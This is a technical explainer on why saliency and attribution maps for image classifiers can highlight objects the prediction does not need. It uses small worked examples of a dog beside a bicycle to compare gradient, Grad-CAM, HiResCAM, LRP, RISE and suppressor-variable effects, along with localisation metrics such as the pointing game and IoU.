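# Robustness of saliency maps to irrelevant objects in the image

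## Saliency maps, irrelevant objects and how localisation is scored

A saliency map is an image-sized array of scores for how much each pixel or region mattered to a model's output. Researchers compute these maps mostly for image classifiers, which are neural networks with millions of weights that people cannot interpret directly, and display them as heatmaps laid over the image. They also call them attribution maps, and call the score of a single pixel, region or object its attribution. The maps are mainly used to check which parts of an image a classifier relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap can expose this kind of fault by highlighting the snow.

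Photographs usually contain more than one object. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog beside a bicycle "dog", and the saliency map for that label is bright on the dog and almost as bright on the bicycle's front wheel. What the map should show on the bicycle depends on what the classifier did with the bicycle and on which of the classifier's outputs the map explains. Most people would expect it to show nothing there, which is sometimes correct.

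A classifier takes an image $x$ and computes one number per class, the logit $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. The label is the class with the largest logit. The target class is the class whose score the map explains. Here it is "dog", but one could also ask for the "bicycle" map of the same photograph, which should be different. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so an object of another class can change the probability of "dog" without changing its logit. Suppose the only classes are dog and bicycle, with logits of 5 and 3. Softmax then gives "dog" a probability of $e^5/(e^5+e^3) \approx 0.88$. If the bicycle is erased, so that its logit falls to 0 while the dog logit stays at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.99. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with raw class scores because lowering the scores of the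 other classes is enough to raise a softmax probability.

### How the methods assign scores

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) sorts the methods by mechanism. Backpropagation methods send a signal back from the output to the pixels, activation methods weight the network's internal feature maps, and perturbation methods change the image and measure the effect on the output.

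The simplest backpropagation method is the gradient, $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the class score changes with a tiny change in pixel $i$. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance, and treated a deep network as roughly linear near a given image. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. This discards the sign, so a bicycle pixel that lowers the dog score can appear as bright as a dog pixel that raises it.

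Gradient times input assigns each pixel the value $x_i \, \partial S_c/\partial x_i$, which in a linear model is exactly what the pixel contributes to the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up in the map. If 0 encodes black, a classifier that correctly finds a black ball on a white background gets a map without the ball. For the same reason, a bicycle that isn't highlighted may be missing from the map only because it is black, even if the classifier relies on it.

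Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with a different defect. Consider a one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. The remedy is to accumulate gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the real one:

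$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example this gives 1, as it should. The attributions always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property known as completeness, and any pixel the function does not depend on gets zero.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image $x$, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j)$, where $M_c$ is the gradient map and each $\varepsilon_j$ is Gaussian noise. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

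Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. Most of these networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, send the gradient back through the network but set it to zero at every ReLU where either the forward input or the backward signal is negative. The resulting map is sharp but, as they note, no longer a true gradient. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried the method on a picture of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. This is only one picture, but it is a reason to be cautious about concluding anything about the class "dog" from a bright bicycle on such a map.

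Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a fixed quantity of relevance and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to its input $i$ the amount

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

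where $a_i$ is the activation of the input and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. If two inputs feed 3 and −1 into a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive 3 and −1. The total stays at 2, and so on down to the pixels, where positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints of this sort rather than by one algorithm. Several rules satisfy them, with different maps as a result, so "the LRP map" of a photograph means little until one names the rule.

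Class activation mapping (CAM) starts much nearer the output. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps $f_k$, coarse grids (14 by 14 cells in several of the networks here) that each respond to some visual pattern. Some architectures pool every feature map over space and then take a weighted sum to get the logit. For those, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, apply the same weights cell by cell, $M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(u,v)$, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Leaving a constant bias aside, the cells add up to the class score. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by taking the weights from gradients:

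$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(u,v)}, \qquad M_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k\Big),$$

with $Z$ the number of cells. The ReLU at the end deletes everything negative. Selvaraju and colleagues put it there because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without it their maps sometimes lit up more than the target.

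Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. In occlusion one slides a grey square over the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out whether a classifier really picks up the object or merely its surroundings, which is the dog-and-bicycle question in its oldest form. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides random parts of the image many times over and gives pixel $i$ the average score of those versions in which it stayed visible:

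$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big],$$

where $m$ is the random mask and $f$ is usually the class probability, not the logit. As the formula in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes plain, this is a mean prediction and not a difference, so a pixel that the model ignores gets something close to the overall average instead of zero. Anyone who reads a RISE map should look for contrast and disregard the absolute level.

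### Four senses of "irrelevant"

Wang and colleagues explain why it is hard to pick the method whose map is correct. An image has perhaps 150,000 pixel values, but the classifier gives only one score for the target class, so infinitely many ways of dividing credit among the pixels add up to that score. A map can be correct only relative to some account of what makes a pixel matter, and at least four such accounts are in use for the bicycle.

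The bicycle may be *disconnected*, meaning that no route through the network leads from its pixels to the dog logit. This hardly ever happens in an ordinary classifier, but experimenters can arrange it, as Rao and colleagues did by cutting the connections between one part of a composite image and the outputs for the other parts. A correct map shows zero on the bicycle (for RISE, the average level). Anything above that is false positive attribution, because the network cannot have used the bicycle as context for the dog.

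The bicycle may instead be *unused*, meaning that it can reach the output but the output is the same without it, say a dog logit of 5 either way. Zero is then the correct attribution only if we read the map as describing the photograph as it stands, or if the score also ignores the bicycle in every partly hidden version of the photograph. Suppose the score is $\max(5d, 2b)$, where $d$ and $b$ equal 1 when the dog and the bicycle are visible and 0 otherwise. The bicycle changes nothing in the full photograph, but it scores 2 on its own when the dog is covered. Occlusion, which hides the bicycle and leaves the dog, gives the bicycle 0. RISE, if it keeps each object half of the time, gives it the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5, against an overall average of 3, so the bicycle comes out slightly warm. Both results are correct, because occlusion measures an effect in the whole photograph, while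 RISE averages over partly hidden versions of it, as do Shapley values, a scheme from game theory.

Most tests on real photographs use "irrelevant" in a weaker sense, to mean that the object belongs to *another class*. The labels are enough to establish this, but they don't show how the object affects the score. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of two birds to which a standard network gave "bird" 100 per cent and "person" 39 per cent. Their map for "person" fell mostly on the left-hand bird. The map is probably right, though it looks absurd, because the picture contains no person from which the 39 per cent could have come. Similarly, when Rao and colleagues put two breeds of dog into one composite image, features of one dog contributed to the logit for the other. A correct map shows whatever effect an object of another class has on the score, whether positive or negative.

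Finally, the bicycle may lower the dog's score. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) calls such a region a *contextual distractor*. If $v(N)$ is the target logit for the complete image and $v(C)$ is the logit for everything except the region, the region is a contextual distractor when $v(N) - v(C) \le -\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$. With a dog logit of 6 without the bicycle and 5 with it, the bicycle qualifies for $\gamma = 1$, even though the label is "dog" in both cases. A correct signed map of the full photograph is negative at the bicycle, and a map that displays only positive values is blank there. An absolute-gradient map may well be bright there, which is defensible as a measure of sensitivity but badly misleading to a viewer who takes brightness for support.

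These senses overlap. When the target is "dog", a bicycle always belongs to another class, but it may also be disconnected, unused or a contextual distractor. Two experiments on "irrelevant objects" may use different senses of the term, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

### Map error and model reliance

When the saliency map for "dog" highlights a bicycle, the map may be wrong about the model, with the method giving the bicycle credit even though the dog logit does not depend on it. Or the map may be right and the model does use the bicycle, perhaps because dogs and bicycles often appeared together in its training images. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, but the user should change the method in the first and distrust the classifier in the second.

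It is often hard to tell from published examples whether the saliency map or the network failed. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) show two images as typical failures of their maps. One map highlights a faucet when the target is the sink, and the other highlights ski poles instead of skis. They explain that these objects often occur together. If that is correct, the network learned to use faucets as evidence of sinks and the map showed this accurately, so the error is in the network.

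Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to test attribution methods. Every empirical test they could think of failed to separate problems with the model, problems with the method, and artefacts from altering the image. They argued from axioms instead, such as the requirement that an input gets zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. The axioms are useful, but they do not settle whether the bicycle should get zero, because a user rarely knows whether the function depends on it. Finding out requires either removing the object and checking whether the logit changes, which risks producing an image unlike anything in the training data, or building a model for which the answer is known beforehand.

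A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, as opposed to what a person expects to see. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, says an explanation should ideally mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. It is easier to check whether a map matches what a person expects. Smilkov and colleagues, for instance, looked at whether the map for "monkey" concentrates on the monkey in a picture of a monkey and a spoon. A faithful map would fail this sensible test if the model used the spoon to predict "monkey".

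### Scoring a map against a drawn region

Localisation scores quantify this expectation. A person outlines the target object with a box or a more exact mask, and the score measures how well the map agrees with the outline.

The pointing game, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the highest point of the map. The map scores a hit if that point lies on an annotated object of the target class, and a miss otherwise. A map for the class "dog" that peaks on the dog's ear therefore scores a hit, however strongly it also highlights the bicycle. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues widened every annotated region by 15 pixels to make the test fairer to coarse maps such as CAM's.

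The game is also easy to win when the target is large and central. Always pointing at the middle of the image scored 69.5 per cent on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection, and 27.7 per cent on the more crowded COCO. LRP, on one of the networks, scored 68.1 per cent on VOC, slightly worse than pointing at the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a difficult subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. There, pointing at the middle scored only 42.6 per cent on VOC and 19.4 per cent on COCO. Ten years later, *READ* (2026) found the same weakness in video, where a control map that marks the centre regardless of input, model or class reached substantial localisation scores.

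The second measure, the attribution share, uses the whole map. It is the positive attribution inside the target region divided by the positive attribution in the entire image. Rao and colleagues compute it on grids of $n \times n$ pictures from different classes. For example, a 2 by 2 grid could have the dog in the top left cell, the bicycle in the top right, and a teapot and a boat below. If the positive attribution for "dog" in these cells is 12, 5, 2 and 1, the dog's share is 12/20, or 0.60, and the bicycle's is 0.25. A map that spreads its attribution evenly also gives the dog 0.25, so that is the baseline. On a 3 by 3 grid, the baseline is 1/9, about 0.11. In an ordinary photograph, it is the fraction of the image that the object fills, so a share of 0.40 is poor for a dog that fills half the picture and good for one that fills a tenth.

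The share drops negative values, so a bicycle cell with 5 units of positive and 9 of negative attribution counts as 5, although its net attribution counts against "dog". The share also depends on where a method sets its zero point. Suppose a model uses only the dog cell, with a dog probability of 0.8 when that cell is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and RISE keeps each cell half of the time, independently. The dog cell then gets 0.8 and each of the others 0.4, for a share of 0.8/2.0 = 0.40. So 60 per cent of the attribution lies outside the target, even though the model ignores the bicycle and RISE works as defined.

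Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover, so a heatmap must first be turned into a region. Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected piece, Selvaraju and colleagues use a threshold of 15 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues tune the threshold separately for each method. A localisation usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. If the dog's box measures 100 by 80 pixels and the map's box covers both the dog and an equally large bicycle beside it, the IoU is 8,000/16,000, or exactly 0.5. A map that marks only the dog's head, a quarter of its box, gets 0.25, even if the head is all the classifier used.

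A map scores well on IoU if it covers the object and well in the pointing game if its peak falls on the object, so the two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one of which subtracts the evidence against the class and so tends to mark only the most distinctive part of the object. On the same type of network, that version scored higher than the other in the pointing game on VOC (85.1 against 79.3 per cent) but had a much higher localisation error with bounding boxes (57.0 against 38.7 per cent).

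None of these scores measures what the model computed. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road, a map that marks the road is correct, but scoring against the box around the car penalises it. The opposite error also occurs, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes. If the dog classifier relies on the bicycle and the map shows only the dog, the map gets a top localisation score but hides the reliance on the bicycle, which the user needed to know about. Grids reduce the problem, since an unrelated picture in the next cell is less likely to serve as context than a road under a car, but they do not remove it, as the two dog breeds show.

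Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with and without an extra training objective that keeps Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the pointing game score rose from 27.2 to 36.0 per cent and the share of attribution inside the tumour from 11.2 to 18.0 per cent. Three faithfulness tests, which remove or restore pixels in order of their attribution, gave mixed results. One improved from 0.73 to 0.78, one worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and one stayed at 0.57. The study shows that localisation can improve clearly without a matching gain in faithfulness. It cannot show that faithfulness was unchanged, because the differences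 in the first two tests are about as large as the variation between subsets of patients, and it used only one dataset, one architecture and one random seed.

In the same data, both networks classified pituitary tumours with over 94 per cent accuracy, but the peak of the saliency map fell on the tumour less than 13 per cent of the time. These maps could still be faithful, because earlier work on this dataset had predicted the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour, using cues from the anatomy and the choice of slice. If a network had learned to use such cues, a faithful map would often peak outside the tumour.

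## Theory: why a map can highlight an object that the prediction does not need

Some false positive attribution follows directly from a method's arithmetic. Networks with two pixels or two cells are enough to show it.

### Multiplying by the input

Suppose a linear model has weights of +1 and −1 on the two pixels that an object covers. Both pixels are 0 without the object and 2 with it. The object adds 2 − 2 = 0 to the logit, so the prediction does not need it. Because the model is linear, its gradient equals the weights, (+1, −1), in both images. But gradient times input changes from (0, 0) to (+2, −2), and a map that shows only positive values assigns the object a score of 2.

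Each score is correct for its own pixel. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the logit by 2, and blacking out the second raises it by 2. The error comes from dropping the −2 and treating what remains as the score for the whole object. Summing the signed scores over the object first gives 0, which is correct. In a real network the cancellation is rarely exact, but filters that detect edges have positive weights right next to negative ones, so a bicycle wheel can receive a lot of positive attribution while hardly changing the logit.

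Integrated gradients also gives (+2, −2) if the baseline is black. If the baseline already has the value 2 at those pixels, it gives (0, 0), and both answers satisfy completeness. The basic LRP rule has the same problem as gradient times input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that the two are identical in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small window). The plain gradient does not change when the object is added here, but its absolute value is 1 at both pixels even when the object is absent.

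### One coefficient for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late convolutional layer, and it can highlight an irrelevant object because it averages gradients across each feature map. Suppose the network has a single feature map with two cells, one on the dog and one on the bicycle, and both have activation 3. The output layer uses only the dog's cell, with weight 1, so the logit is 3 and the gradients at the two cells are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies each cell's activation by that average, so both cells get 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

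Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and then adds up the feature maps:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(u,v)}\, f_k(u,v).$$

The dog now gets 3 and the bicycle 0.

Averaging can even make the map peak on an object that counts against the class. Suppose the weights are 3 on the dog and −1 on the bicycle, with activations 1 and 2. The bicycle lowers the logit by 2, but the average gradient is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so Grad-CAM gives the dog 1 and the bicycle 2. For any one feature map, Grad-CAM can only copy the pattern of activations or, when the coefficient is negative, invert it. The final ReLU is supposed to remove evidence for other classes, but it does not remove the bicycle here because the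 bicycle's value is positive.

Averaging the gradients does no harm at the last convolutional layer of ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. These networks average each feature map over all positions and then apply one linear layer, so every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, $w_k^c/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of cells. Averaging the gradients therefore leaves them unchanged. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at this layer, up to a constant that does not affect the displayed map. If the two-cell network averages its cells and then applies weight 1, its logit is again 3, but each cell now contributes 1.5. Grad-CAM produces the same map as in the first example, which is correct for this network.

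| What the network does | Activations (dog, bicycle) | Weights (dog, bicycle) | Logit | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the dog's cell | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 0 |
| Averages both cells | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Counts the bicycle against the dog | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3, −2 |

HiResCAM is exact in all three rows because the last convolutional layer feeds a single linear layer. The logit is then a sum of weight times activation over all cells, plus a constant, and HiResCAM's values are the terms of that sum. This proof no longer applies when several layers follow the convolutions, as in the older VGG networks. A disconnected cell still gets 0 because its gradient is 0, but HiResCAM divides credit among the connected cells using only a local approximation.

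These examples use hand-picked weights. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that random weights produce the same fault. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. They set to zero every linear weight that reads the lower half of the pooled feature maps, so the network cannot see the lower half of the image, apart from a strip along the border. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. Their Theorem 3 states that if $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of every cell, including the cells in the unseen half, satisfies

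$$\mathbb{E}[M_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h' \times w'$ their size afterwards (with $h'$ even), and $m_{ij}$ the patch of the image that the cell responds to. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black.

Each coefficient is an average of random weights from the upper half, so it is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM applies it to the whole feature map. The score of a cell before the final ReLU is therefore a random sum with mean zero. The ReLU sets negative scores to 0, which makes the average score positive. This happens in both halves of the image, so a bright bicycle in the unseen half has the same expected score as an equally bright one in the seen half. However, a given unseen cell gets exactly 0 in about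 half of the random draws, which limits the strength of the theorem.

The theorem covers an untrained network with one linear layer. To extend it to trained networks, Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that networks often stay close to their initial weights during training, but this is weak support. Their stronger evidence is that they found the same fault in a trained masked network, for every CAM variant they tested except HiResCAM.

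Grad-CAM++, XGradCAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM fail together because they all use one coefficient per feature map, even though they compute it in different ways. Ablation-CAM, for instance, deletes a feature map and takes the relative drop in the score as the coefficient. In the first two-cell example, the deletion lowers the logit from 3 to 0, so the coefficient is 1 and both cells get 3. The coefficient comes from a real intervention on the network, but the method also applies it to cells that had nothing to do with the drop.

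On photographs, Grad-CAM's blur can even look like an improvement. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, using two networks that end in one linear layer without averaging. Grad-CAM had the higher mean IoU with the outlined objects, 31.8 against 29.1 per cent on one network and 29.4 against 28.9 on the other. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's to be larger and more focused on the object for most classes. HiResCAM is exact for these networks at the level of cells, so Grad-CAM localised slightly better despite being less faithful. On chest CT scans, the same blur made Grad-CAM highlight the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

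### Cells and patches that carry information from elsewhere

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells, but a cell's activation depends on all the pixels in its receptive field, which is usually much larger than the square it lights up on the heatmap. In their trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut off 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps, but only 54 of the 224 pixel rows in the image lost all influence on the output. If a dog stands beside a bicycle, the cell over the front wheel may be active because of the dog's head. Even if a method credits that cell correctly, the heatmap will highlight the wheel.

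Vision transformers mix positions much more thoroughly. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a vector, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, attention passes information between the patches by computing weighted averages of their vectors. The vector at the bicycle's position may therefore contain information about the dog, and a saliency method that reads a late layer will then place that information at the bicycle instead of the dog.

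Suppose the dog's patch starts with 4 units of evidence for "dog" and the bicycle's patch with 0. One attention layer replaces the content at each position with the average of the two, so both positions hold 2, and the output adds them to a logit of 4. Gradient times activation after this layer assigns 2 to the dog and 2 to the bicycle. This correctly divides the logit between the two vectors after the attention layer, but the bicycle's pixels contributed nothing. Tracing the computation back through the attention layer to the original patches assigns 4 to the dog and 0 to the bicycle.

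Real transformers differ from this example in two ways. First, each layer adds the mixed vector to the old one, so a position keeps some of its own content. How much mixing has happened by the last layer depends on the trained model. Second, the attention weights depend on what the patches contain. If the bicycle receives 75 per cent of the attention at both positions, each position holds only 1 unit of dog evidence, and the bicycle lowers the dog logit from 4 to 2. A method that treats the attention weights as fixed cannot show this effect, because the bicycle's own vector still contains no evidence for or against "dog".

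### Maps that hardly depend on the chosen class

Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules may also highlight the bicycle on the "dog" map simply because they highlight it for any class.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traced guided backpropagation's highlighting of irrelevant objects to its rule of discarding negative signals. The simplest network in the paper has one convolutional layer and one linear layer, all with random Gaussian weights. For a given patch of the image, a filter contributes to the map only if it responds positively to the patch and its weight for the class is positive. Random filters point in all directions, but the average of those that respond positively to the patch has the same direction as the patch. If the patch is (1, 0), the contributing filters all have a positive first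 entry, while their second entries average out to 0. Adding up these filters therefore reproduces the patch, and doing this for every patch reproduces the image.

The class affects the map only through the positive weights, which have the same average for every class. By Theorem 1 of Nie and colleagues, the map for any class is therefore approximately the input image if there are enough filters. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1. The plain gradient also keeps the negative weights, which cancel the positive ones on average. The map of a random network is then noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing.

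A trained network returns only part of the image because its filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues argue that in a trained VGG-16 this filtering is about the same for all classes. They infer from histograms of two units' weights that different units send back nearly the same picture, but this step is shaky because two histograms can match even if the large weights are in different places. Their measurements are more convincing. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the plain gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than the guided maps did. They also altered one picture of a panda imperceptibly until the network called it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

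A saliency map must change with the class to be class-specific, but that alone is not enough. Draelos and Carin consider pixel-level gradient maps too noisy to be class-specific in practice, although Nie and colleagues found them highly sensitive to the class. Both can be right, because noise can change completely from one class to the next without being concentrated on the dog or the bicycle.

In LRP the problem arises when a rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions. This is the $z^+$ rule, also written LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$, which Zhang and colleagues' excitation backprop also uses. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose each layer has one unit for the dog and one for the bicycle, and each unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit for the same object in the layer below and 40 per cent to the other unit there.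 A map for "dog" starts from (1, 0) and a map for "bicycle" from (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and after five they agree to three decimals.

Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to the same pattern, differing only in scale. Rescaling the map for display removes that difference, so the information about the chosen class is lost. One condition is that the units have overlapping inputs. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so they converge more slowly than fully connected ones, and a dog and a bicycle that are far apart in the image may stay partly separate in the map.

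The effect is large in ordinary networks. On 200 ImageNet images, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They suggest that people missed the problem partly because images in the standard test collections show only one class of object. If a photograph shows only a dog, a map that marks every object will still correctly mark the dog.

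The basic LRP rule keeps negative relevance and does not converge, but it has the same cancellation problem as gradient times input. DeepLIFT, a related method, was the only modified rule in the study to pass. It compares the activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions mix. A popular compromise uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that separates positive from negative contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps respond to the later layers, but Sixt and colleagues found that these layers mostly rescale regions of a fixed underlying picture. On ResNet-50, the compromise did not prevent convergence.

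Methods usually correct for the loss of class information by subtraction. Contrastive LRP, from Gu, Yang and Tresp, computes one map for the target class and another for all other classes combined, scales each to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive values. If the "dog" map assigns 0.52 to the dog and 0.48 to the bicycle, and the map for the other classes assigns them 0.46 and 0.54, the differences are +0.06 and −0.06, so only the dog remains. Contrastive excitation backprop changes only the last layer, where it subtracts what the $z^+$ rule would give if all the weights had the opposite sign.

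Both variants make the map more class-specific, but Sixt and colleagues object that neither removes the convergence, and that the maps would become insensitive to the class again with more fully connected layers under the subtraction. Subtraction can also hide an object that the logit relies on. Suppose the dog logit has relevance of 0.7 on the dog and 0.3 on the bicycle, while the other classes have 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is +0.5 on the dog and −0.5 on the bicycle, so the contrastive map shows only the dog. That map may fairly explain why the label is "dog" and not "bicycle", but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the dog logit ignores the bicycle.

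Nie and colleagues call guided backpropagation in principle unrelated to the network's decision. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead describes maps from such methods as showing the input information that goes into the decision, and points out that these maps have helped people detect spurious correlations. On this reading, a bright bicycle means that the network processed the bicycle. Its brightness still does not measure how much the bicycle mattered for "dog".

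### Random masks and whatever is visible with the target

RISE scores a pixel by averaging the model's output over the masked images that show that pixel. A bicycle that does not affect the "dog" prediction therefore gets the overall average only if its visibility is independent of the dog's. If the "dog" probability is 0.8 when the dog is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and the masks show each object half of the time, the overall average is 0.4 and the dog's score is 0.8.

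But Petsiuk and colleagues made their masks by enlarging small random grids, so neighbouring pixels tend to appear and disappear together. If the dog is visible in 75 per cent of the masks that show the bicycle, the bicycle gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. This is 0.2 above the average, while the dog is 0.4 above it, so the bicycle gets half of the dog's contrast just by being next to it. An identical bicycle at the other end of the image would not stand out from the average.

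The random choice of masks also affects the bicycle's score. With 100 masks, about 50 show the bicycle, and the standard error of its score is $0.4/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.06. With 4,000 masks it is below 0.01. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists instability from sampling as a failure mode of RISE. Using more masks reduces this sampling error but not the effect of neighbouring positions. A finer grid weakens that effect, but its masks rarely hide a whole object.

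### Suppressor variables

In most of the cases so far, the map highlights an object the model does not use. A suppressor variable, by contrast, is an input the model uses even though it is unrelated to the label. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) raised the problem for recordings of brain activity, where a sensor that picks up only noise can receive a large weight.

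*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) presents the simplest example, which has two inputs. Applied to the dog and the bicycle, let $z$ be +1 if the picture shows a dog and −1 if it shows some other animal. A pixel on the animal measures $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the lighting. A pixel on the bicycle measures only the lighting, $x_2 = \eta$. Guessing the animal from $x_2$ alone is no better than tossing a coin, but a model with weights (1, −1) computes $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and is always right. If the picture shows another animal and the lighting is 3, the inputs are 2 and 3 and the output is correctly −1. If someone paints the bicycle black, $x_2$ becomes 0, the output becomes 2, and the model wrongly predicts a dog.

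The weights here are (1, −1), the same as for the two-pixel object at the beginning. Removing that object had no effect on the prediction, but removing the bicycle ruins it. The gradient maps look alike in the two cases.

Wilming and colleagues also analyze a general version, in which both inputs contain Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier has weights in the ratio of 1 to $-c\,s_1/s_2$. In one example, $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, which makes the second weight −1.01. The uninformative input's weight is then slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's, and other settings make it more than twice as large, so ignoring inputs with low scores would not remove the uninformative one.

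They derive that, for this classifier, the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the input) and SHAP (the usual approximation to Shapley values) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Standard LRP does too in linear models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same in simulations. Pixel flipping, a common faithfulness test that removes inputs and records how much the predictions worsen, also gives the suppressor a non-zero score, so it would confirm a map that highlights the suppressor.

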